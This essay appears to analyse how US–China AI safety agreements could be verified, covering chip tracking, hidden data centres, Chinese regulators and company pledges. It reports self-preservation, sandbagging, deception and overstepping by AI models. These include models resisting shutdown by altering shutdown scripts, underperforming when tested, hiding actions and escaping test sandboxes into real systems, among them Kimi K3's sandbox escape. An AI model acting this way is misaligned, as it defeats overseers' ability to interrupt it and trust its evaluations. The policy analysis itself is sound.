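Evidence of compliance with a principle comes mostly from published documents. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. If China published an order that an officer must approve every drone strike, other governments could at least cite it to Beijing. The order would show that the armed forces had adopted the principle, but not that drone units obeyed it in battle.

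Safety procedures produce test records and incident reports, which other governments can compare with other evidence. A test record should name the model version, so that an outsider can ask whether the developer released that version or a later one. Victims of an incident often have their own logs. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's network on Monday and Beijing didn't send a warning until Friday, the hospital's logs would show the delay.

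The US–China channel still had no agreed definition of an incident in September, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*. Without one, neither side can show that the other has broken its promise to report. Godek and Elmgren propose that the two governments also consult and review each incident afterwards, which would let them compare their records.

Checking limits on AI training requires physical evidence, such as chip inventories, electricity use and inspections. These limits are the hardest commitments to check because a government has to show that something did not happen. Inspectors may be able to confirm that one data centre did not train an oversized model, but they can't visit every building in China or the United States.

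### From declaration to check

Suppose the two countries agreed to test every very large model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, describes how such a rule could work. Each state would first declare any AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Other parties would then check four claims.

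1. The declared model really came from the declared code and data. Inspectors could rerun parts of the training and see whether they get the same result.
2. The model really has the properties the state claims, including its scores on the weapons test.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work. If a centre's chips were busy for 90 days and the declared jobs account for only 60, inspectors would ask about the other 30.
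4. The state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A state that wanted to cheat would falsify whichever claim was easiest to fake, so excellent checks on the first three claims are of little use if the check on the fourth is weak.

Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent ways to gather evidence about compliance. Security features inside AI chips could log what the chips do. Separate devices could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure their power use. The other three rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

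Each method of checking compliance has a different weakness. Chip features give the closest view, but one side may not trust the company that made the chip. Power sensors can miss small computing jobs that fall within their margin of error. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. When the government is behind the breach, an employee who reports it takes a serious personal risk, and the authors discuss how to protect such people from the state. The authors think people will be able to get round the chip and sensor methods until engineers make substantial progress.

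The proposal also leaves out small-scale work, so that inspectors need not intrude on small businesses or home computers. As a result, a few people running a dangerous model on a small number of chips would mostly fall outside it.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The information one government needs to check compliance may endanger the other's security. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a US–China agreement under which each side must declare in advance any training run above a set size. To check that a run stayed within its declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information would show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which centres do national security work. The risk grows as analysis improves, because a government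 may store records that look harmless now and learn more from them later with better AI.

Harack and colleagues offer a partial answer. Trusted hardware produces a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, from the code and data that a data centre processes. The string reveals nothing about the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different string. The developer hands over the strings instead of the data.

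Later, the developer sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and secured together. Software there recalculates the strings to confirm the data is genuine, then runs the other country's secret tests on it. Only the test results leave the building. A Chinese company could therefore show that its model had failed to produce instructions for a pathogen, without revealing the model to the Americans or seeing their questions.

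The weak point is the hardware that produces the strings. Some leading chips already have suitable features, called confidential computing, but researchers do not yet know how well these resist a determined state. New features would take years to reach enough chips, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices on a data centre's network. Engineers could make these with older technology that both sides can inspect, perhaps after only months of focused work, but the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown.

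*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that inspectors need not attach a device to every chip. The recording would provide raw evidence of how the centre used its chips, but inspectors would still have to work out whether that use broke a rule.

### Finding undeclared data centres

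None of these devices helps if a government leaves a data centre off its list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden centres is the part most likely to fail. The paper's main yardstick is the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Satellites reliably spot centres with about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. Smaller centres look more like ordinary buildings.

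How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want Washington and Beijing to lead a group of countries that caps the size of training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list this proposal's ban as starting at 10²⁴ operations, counting all the arithmetic used to train a model. Two of the other proposals set the threshold a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. The times in this table are rough calculations that assume each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

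| Size of hidden centre | Power | What a satellite would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | A large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

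Exceeding the higher limit would require a data centre that is probably too large to hide, but someone could exceed the lower limit in under a year with hardware that fits in a shipping container. Negotiators would still be under pressure to choose the lower limit, because it covers more of the dangerous work and better training methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires.

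Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres. A 10-megawatt load that runs day and night could come from a data centre, a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Other governments would also need the local power company's cooperation to see the records, whereas they can collect satellite images without anyone's permission.

Sales records are another source. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It could trace about 1.1 million of the rest only as far as China, and nearly 3.4 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners elsewhere. A hidden data centre of 10,000 chips would need less than one per cent of those in the Chinese group. However, most of the chips not traced to a specific company are outside China, so the gap is not specific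 to China.

Tracking new chips from the factory is more promising, because very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines and memory they depend on. If every new chip went into a monitored data centre, inspectors would only have to search for older chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out much of what a Chinese negotiator would worry about, including legal and political objections and how China and the United States would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

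### Copies and open-weight models

These proposals concentrate on chips partly because models are easy to copy. A model is a set of files, and an inspector can watch an engineer delete them and still not know whether somebody kept a copy. Knowledge spreads just as easily. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on declared chips can't stop researchers from developing better training methods in small secret centres and using them there.

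Developers publish open-weight models so that others can copy them. Nobody can recall those copies, so any rule requiring developers to be able to shut down or withdraw a model has to apply before publication.

This matters especially for China, whose companies have published many of their best models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. American companies, including Airbnb, also use them. If Beijing promised that every Chinese model would have a working shutdown mechanism, it could not keep that promise for copies that American companies run.

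Open publication makes some verification easier. A laboratory in London can download a Chinese open-weight model, run its own tests and compare the results with the developer's report without a visa or an agreement. It can't examine the training data this way, or versions that the company never published.

MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users. Chinese authorities could then withdraw a dangerous model, but foreign researchers would lose their easiest way to check what it can do. Other governments would have to request access they now have without needing permission.

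### Tests that give different answers

Even with full access, two honest laboratories may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a particular cyberattack on each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will probably report a failure, while one that allows 100 independent attempts has a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Both reports would be accurate, but the laboratories could disagree about whether the model is covered by an agreement that requires developers to hold back models that "can" carry out the attack.

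Besides the number of attempts, testers choose which tools the model may use, how much time it gets and how hard they try to get past its safeguards. If China and the United States used different methods, each could accuse the other of hiding a danger when only their tests differed. A shared method would solve this, but developers would then know what to prepare for. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep part of their tests secret for that reason.

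The model itself may also mislead testers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk, according to *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express. A company could also deliberately make its model recognise a foreign evaluator's questions and answer them harmlessly.

Rerunning a model is also an inexact check, because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different hardware. Inspectors have to allow enough variation to avoid accusing companies that did nothing wrong, but not so much that a company could substitute a different model.

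### How likely detection has to be

Verification can discourage cheating without catching every breach. Suppose a government gains G from a secret breach if nobody detects it and loses L if somebody does. If the probability of detection is p, its expected gain is (1 − p)G − pL. The breach stops being worthwhile when p is greater than G/(G + L).

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the loss from being caught is 30, the chance of detection must exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent, to deter cheating. If the loss is only 5, that threshold rises to 10/15, or 67 per cent, so weak penalties require much better detection.

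Several weak methods used together are more likely to reveal a breach than any one of them alone. If each of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe had a 10 per cent chance of revealing a breach, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 47 per cent, which would be enough to deter the first breach but not the second.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the government loses everything it gained once it is caught. But researchers can't forget what they learned, and a trained AI system still works after the penalty. If the government keeps the gain, the threshold detection rate is G/L, which is 33 per cent with a loss of 30. With a loss of 5, no detection rate is high enough. Early detection therefore matters, because inspectors who stop a training run in its second week deny the government most of the benefit.

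A government may also think the gain from cheating is enormous. War on the Rocks notes that a large enough lead in AI might be permanent and decisive. If Chinese or American leaders believed this and put the gain at 1,000, a loss of 30 would deter them only if detection were 97 per cent likely. A country that expects to win such a lead has little reason to accept monitoring.

False alarms are also left out. If inspectors checked 200 law-abiding data centres and wrongly flagged 2 per cent, they would make four false accusations in each round. Between governments that already distrust each other, these could do more damage than one missed breach.

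The model also takes the loss as given, but someone has to impose it. China and the United States can each veto penalties in the UN Security Council, so the realistic consequences are trade measures, a damaged reputation and the collapse of the agreement. A company might also break the rules without its government's knowledge, and penalties aimed at the government would then work only if it could control the company.

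Governments decide how much doubt about compliance they will accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but according to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical calculation. Later that year, the two countries signed a treaty that excluded underground tests. An AI agreement could likewise cover the largest civilian data centres and exclude military ones, which would make it easier to sign but give both sides an obvious place to do forbidden work.

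### Methods that exist and methods on paper

Much of the research describes equipment that nobody has built. The table separates what governments could use now from what they would still have to develop.

| Method | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies and test reports | In use | Authors choose what to publish |
| Satellite images of large data centres | In use | Unreliable below about 10 MW |
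| Inspections on site | Possible now; China and the United States have not agreed to any for AI | Need many staff and reveal secrets |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible at short notice | Depend on people's honesty and courage |
| Confidential computing | Built into some leading chips | Unproven against a determined state |
| Checks on a chip's location, user and use | Proposed; about a year to put in place | Need cooperation or trust in the chip |
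| Network recorders and power sensors | Proposed; months to years | Few tests under attack |
| Neutral data centre | Proposed | Both sides must build and guard it |
| New verification features inside chips | Proposed; several years | Nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as "currently deployable" but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough audits, which include short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, are not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that greater access can often make up for missing technology.

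The methods that work today are therefore mostly intrusive. A government that would accept a sealed recorder on its network, but not a foreign inspector in the building, has to wait until such a recorder is developed. The lack of less intrusive methods is a more practical obstacle for China than any wording in the Paris Call, and it applies equally to the United States.

### Tracking features in chips

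The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows how easily a tool for verification can look like a tool for spying to the other side. In May 2025 the American congressman Bill Foster proposed requiring Nvidia to build tracking functions into its chips to prevent smuggling to China, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk that the H20 chips it sold there contained back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device or control it.

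In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator referred to the American calls for tracking. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), and told Nvidia to submit proof. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*.

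Nvidia was in a difficult position, since a company can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden function. The regulator's public notice relied on statements by American politicians and experts and did not present any back door found by Chinese engineers. Beijing may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, though this is a guess. The concern itself was reasonable, because members of Congress were openly asking for the feature.

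A location check can be fairly simple. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. The check need not reveal what the chip is computing. Remote shutdown is much more threatening, because whoever controls it could switch off computers in Chinese hospitals or banks during a crisis.

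In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think that within about a year authorities could introduce some checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. They designed the checks for American export controls but suggest that the same methods could help monitor international agreements. That is technically true, but a check that the US Commerce Department runs to enforce its own rules is politically very different from one whose results go to both governments. Chinese officials who have dealt with the first kind may not trust the second.

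Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, so China cannot dismiss remote shutdown as a fringe idea. Baker and colleagues urge caution with tools that both check compliance and enforce it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under such a rule, Washington could not turn off chips in China unless Beijing or a third party also agreed. A simpler solution would be to leave out remote shutdown and use only location checks, though enforcement would be slower.

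China and the United States would presumably distrust each other's evaluation software, as they already distrust each other's AI models. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to remove models from the American developer Anthropic, citing security flaws that they say allow US surveillance. American agencies ban Chinese models from government systems for similar reasons.

### Access to laboratories in China and the United States

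Chinese regulators can already see much of the information a verification agreement would require. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that they may inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services for the Chinese public. But the rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Framework 3.0 recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not legally binding. The binding rules apply to public services, so they may not cover a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research.

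The information therefore exists in China, but foreigners have no right to it. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether this would cover a foreign evaluation institute, so a cautious company would probably ask officials first. Beijing could send summaries from its own regulators or testing bodies instead, but other governments would have to trust them.

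American laboratories are not open to Chinese evaluators either. The voluntary accord that American companies signed at the White House in September provides for "independent auditors", according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). The US government's testing centre had carried out about 40 evaluations by May but had not said which models it tested, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Chinese officials therefore had no list they could use to check whether a particular American model had passed.

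The United States has its own reasons for reluctance. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that technical exchanges could help China catch up, and that even a lead of a few months might matter. It describes talks about risk management frameworks as safer. President Trump said in September that he did not want to share American advances with Beijing, An ninh Thủ đô reported.

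Before the leaders met that month, a Chinese account with links to state media made the opposite demand, that substantive talks begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies, according to the Associated Press. This isn't an official position, but if each country waits for the other to open its laboratories first, neither will learn whether the other's offer is serious.

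*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. If engineers from each side designed a network recorder together and then tried to break it, neither government would have to rely on a device that the other had built alone. The engineers could use older chip technology and made-up data, which would reveal far less than an exchange about frontier models.

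## Chinese agencies and companies as partners in safety work

Chinese regulators can already obtain much of the information that outside checks on AI would need, but it is less clear which of them could promise to share it. Suppose China signed an agreement requiring developers to test, before release, each frontier model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and requiring governments to warn each other of serious incidents within 48 hours. Several ministries, a standards committee, a group of research institutes and the companies themselves would all have to act for China to keep that promise.

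### From the negotiating table to the laboratory

The foreign ministry would probably negotiate the text. Sun Xiaobo, a senior ministry official for AI affairs, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But China does not always send the same people. Foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led its delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks with the United States, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit in February 2025 as Xi Jinping's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Trade officials led the talks with Washington in September 2026. Diplomats and trade officials don't supervise AI developers, so a negotiator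 who promised a warning within 48 hours would be relying on other agencies to deliver it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would be the natural agency to write the rule. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) explains that the regulator relies on a standards committee, TC260, which works with industry experts to turn policy from above into technical standards that engineers can follow. Other agencies also have a say. The regulator issued its May 2026 policy on AI agents together with the state's economic planner and the industry ministry, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In it, they ask developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The science ministry published ethical norms in 2021 that included keeping AI under human control.

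Chinese officials have a system in mind for the tests. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft China's latest AI safety framework, described it in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. The company assesses its own model, an outside body verifies the result, and regulators recheck some cases. For the cyberattack test, a developer would run it, an institute would repeat it, and the regulator would occasionally review both results.

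Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, admitted in the same report that parts of this are missing. He said China urgently needed routine specialist testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. His remarks deserve some weight because he had no obvious reason to play down his own agency's work.

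It is less clear who would receive incident reports. The cyberspace regulator seems the most likely recipient, but the framework still refers to building early-warning and emergency-response systems, which suggests that these are incomplete. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told the broadcaster that industry bodies could pass incident notices to users and security companies. That would help protect Chinese hospitals, but not foreign ones.

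Suppose an AI agent being tested in Hangzhou breaks into a hospital network in Kenya. The company has to establish what happened and tell the regulator. The regulator may want to consult the state security ministry because a foreign network is involved, and the foreign ministry then has to tell the Kenyan government. If each of these four bodies takes half a day, the 48 hours will have passed before the hospital hears anything, even though nobody has tried to hide the incident.

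Secrecy could make the delay much longer. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced AI models with domestic companies, and said they might make leaking proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which cites Reuters. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, adds that the commerce ministry led the discussions and that they covered key training data. By late October *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety research group Concordia AI, was analysing "China's new AI export controls" and concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. Companies might still be unsure whether a detailed test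 report counts as controlled technology, and a cautious lawyer would advise them to ask before sending one abroad.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a serious accident could make Beijing less open. In Trivium China's autumn 2026 podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she takes China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that it would withhold information about what had happened. This is an outsider's inference from a single, very different emergency. But a notification duty matters most after a serious accident, so a government that reported only small incidents would be a poor partner.

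The armed forces are largely outside this system. They answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, not to the cyberspace regulator or the civilian ministries. Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments in September 2026 to be cautious with military AI, but a TC260 standard would not by itself bind a military laboratory. The military would need its own orders, which it might well not publish.

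| Step | Who would probably do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the text | Foreign ministry, or trade officials in talks with Washington | Neither supervises AI developers |
| Write the rule | Cyberspace regulator and TC260, with the industry ministry and economic planner | Several agencies must agree |
| Test the model | The developer, then an outside institute | Gaps in routine specialist testing |
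| Receive incident reports | Probably the cyberspace regulator | Warning system still incomplete |
| Tell other governments | Foreign ministry, after clearance from other agencies | Delay, secrecy and export rules |
| Apply the rule to the armed forces | Central Military Commission | Needs separate orders |

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Foreign AI safety institutes that want a Chinese partner usually look to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research institutions launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They concluded that its main job was to represent China in international conversations about AI, and that it also advised the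 government.

The Association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that its role may be to provide support services, or to argue for industrial development so that the Association doesn't represent only safety researchers.

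| | The Association | British and American institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing institutions | New government organisations |
| Main work | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Test models, do research and work with foreign counterparts |
| Model tests | None of its own; some members run them | Yes |
| People | Experts with posts elsewhere, many at Tsinghua | Government staff |
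| Authority | Leaders claim official support; exact relationship unclear | Part of government, though companies first gave access voluntarily |

Several members of the Association test models for content the Chinese government considers harmful, such as material that damages the national image, and for dangers that concern foreign institutes, such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The Association has no laboratory of its own, so a foreign institute that wanted to compare methods would have to find the right member, though the Association could make the introduction.

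The people involved in the Association are more impressive than the organisation itself, whose listed address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is closely connected with the Association, although its website does not mention her. They can take an idea from a foreign conference to senior officials, but they cannot order a company to hand over a model.

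The Chinese government chose a network partly to avoid choosing between rival groups. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing bodies. Because the Association is a network, the people foreign officials reach through it can explain Chinese policy much better than they can commit China to anything.

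The Association's future role is also uncertain. When China proposed a world AI organisation, WAICO, in 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO would in effect replace the Association as Beijing's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The latest framework gives this prediction some support, because its principle on international cooperation names WAICO as a platform to use. But WAICO is a multinational organisation, and a British or Japanese testing institute would still need a Chinese partner.

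### Whether the missing counterpart has blocked cooperation

The best candidate for a case of blocked cooperation is the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024 without China. The Association did not yet exist, and *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (DigiChina, 2025) reports that China's part in the institutes' meetings and joint tests was uncertain before it was founded. An organiser who wanted to invite China may not have known which of the rival Chinese groups to contact.

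But France was a founding member of the network and did not announce its own institute until January 2025, so lacking an institute evidently did not keep out a country the other members wanted. China has had a body that calls itself the counterpart to these institutes since February 2025, and there is no public evidence that this led to an invitation. Politics among the founding members explains China's exclusion at least as well as the way China organises its safety work.

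Other cooperation went ahead without one designated Chinese counterpart. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and in 2026 it agreed to an incident channel with the United States through trade officials. No documented project has failed because foreigners could not find the right Chinese office. The lack of a single counterpart is more likely to cause problems later, when somebody has to carry out an agreement. Asia Society foresees this difficulty for the talks with Washington.

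### Severe risks in Framework 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, is the clearest official account of how China sees dangerous AI. The cyberspace regulator guided the drafting, and research institutes and companies took part, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice on Xinhua's Chinese site (新华网). The South Korean news site OhmyNews counts 26 drafting bodies.

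Earlier versions already dealt with loss of control, but as something that might happen one day. The 2024 version did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times reported that the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment found the 2025 version's countermeasures for such dangers weak.

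TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on model behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models refused to stop when told to and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. In some cases, models broke out of the test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside. The framework concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt a model and casts doubt on safety evaluations.

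This is close to the list of incidents that opens the Call for Control, the Nordic text that China has not endorsed. The framework's preface also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether its pace and direction will exceed human foresight and control. One of the framework's general principles is to study shared norms for catastrophic risks. A Chinese negotiator who claimed not to recognise these dangers would contradict a document that a Chinese government regulator supervised.

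The text acknowledges the known weaknesses of open-weight models, but it also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to audit a safety system that the developer designed alone. That criticism applies to the leading American companies, but a foreign government could cite it against China if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models.

The new version gives companies more practical guidance than the old ones did. One appendix grades risks by how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it. OhmyNews reports five grades and compares the appendix on agents to personnel management. Under that appendix, a company gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When the agent's work is over, the company withdraws the agent's credentials and removes any process it has left running. Companies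 could take these steps now, and inspectors could check most of them.

The same document also treats American policy as a safety problem. Among the risks inherent in AI, it lists export controls and other "unilateral" measures by certain countries that might cut off chips, software and services. The concern has some basis, since an AI system in a Chinese hospital, for example, could fail if it suddenly lost its supplier. But including it in a joint text would be awkward, because Washington is unlikely to agree to list its own trade policy as an AI risk alongside runaway models.

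Chinese state newspapers attacked a safety proposal in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower AI development. China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The newspapers were criticizing an arrangement among companies, not a commitment between governments. Even so, the suspicion that talk of safety conceals an attempt to hold China back appears in China's official media, not only in the theories of foreign analysts.

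The framework is voluntary. In an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told the state broadcaster that regulators can still use it as a standard when they judge a company, and that following it may win users' trust. Chinese companies therefore have good reason to take it seriously, but a foreign government can't assume that they have. The framework also makes innovation and development the first priority.

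### The rules that bind

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI describes Chinese AI policy as layered, ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). Framework 3.0 is near the voluntary end. The binding regulations mostly cover content and public-facing services.

China introduced a regulation on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and one on deepfakes in 2022. The deepfake regulation requires conspicuous labels on synthetic content. According to Singer and colleagues, the 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to assess the safety of their services, with the main emphasis on keeping out politically sensitive material. TC260 then published a standard on preparing training data without such material. Developers must also register their generative AI services. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, calls registration a "survival condition"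 because an unregistered company cannot legally enter the market.

In China, political content is subject to enforceable duties, while the most severe risks are still largely a matter of guidance. For example, a chatbot that readily criticises the Communist Party's leaders would run into binding rules before its launch. A company that keeps a model for its own research and never checks whether it will resist a shutdown command would be ignoring the framework's advice, but that advice is not legally binding.

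China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which may narrow the gap. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, had said on 1 September that frontier models which escape their test environments and attack real systems needed particular vigilance. If the final standard requires developers to test for such escapes, China will have a domestic requirement quite similar to those in the Nordic and French texts.

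### What companies have promised and done

Chinese companies have a mixed record on safety pledges. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Seoul pledges of May 2024. The signers promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond as a model approached them. By October 2025 the Chinese signers had not done so, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. This is the clearest case on record of a Chinese party signing an international safety commitment without visibly following through, although companies made the promise and the government had no duty to enforce it.

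Seventeen companies made a pledge within China in December 2024, and according to the article, DeepSeek was absent from the second round in 2025. Its absence matters because it was then China's most famous developer, but it may have stayed out for many reasons, such as a small staff or a dislike of publicity. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework for managing frontier risks, which shows that Chinese researchers know how to write one, but the framework does not bind companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

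Companies' behaviour seems to have changed more in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which gives a developer time to notice problems before everyone has access. In October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and DeepSeek's methods against "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task. Later that month it reported that Moonshot's Kimi models had curbs on offensive cyber use. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have also begun to talk publicly about safety evaluation, according to Tsinghua CISS, which Fu Ying leads.

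Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argued on 1 December that Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. The changes at ByteDance and Z.ai support her argument, but a new safety department is little evidence of commitment until it delays a product or publishes findings that embarrass the company. All of these steps are also voluntary, and a company under commercial pressure could quietly drop them.

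The Government of the Netherlands lists nine companies that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call, and none of them is Chinese. This is weak evidence of reluctance, since France may not have invited any Chinese companies. But their absence leaves other governments without a promise from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot to cite, while roughly 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese one, according to Trivium.

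### What outside tests have found

Published tests show the risks better than pledges do, though they don't yet allow a fair ranking of Chinese and American companies. In late 2025 a large state-affiliated Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. In this kind of test, evaluators send a model harmful requests and record whether it refuses. The published result is evidence that Chinese institutions, even those with state links, don't produce only reassuring evaluations.

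Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The group launched a second version of the platform in July, and its August update was much more worrying. Risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may account for some of this change, because a new set of tests can move an index even if the models have stayed the same. Neither headline result separates Chinese models from foreign ones.

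In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, The Straits Times reported. A sandbox is a closed computer environment meant to keep a model away from real systems. American models had done similar things that summer, so this is evidence that Chinese models share the problem but not that they are worse.

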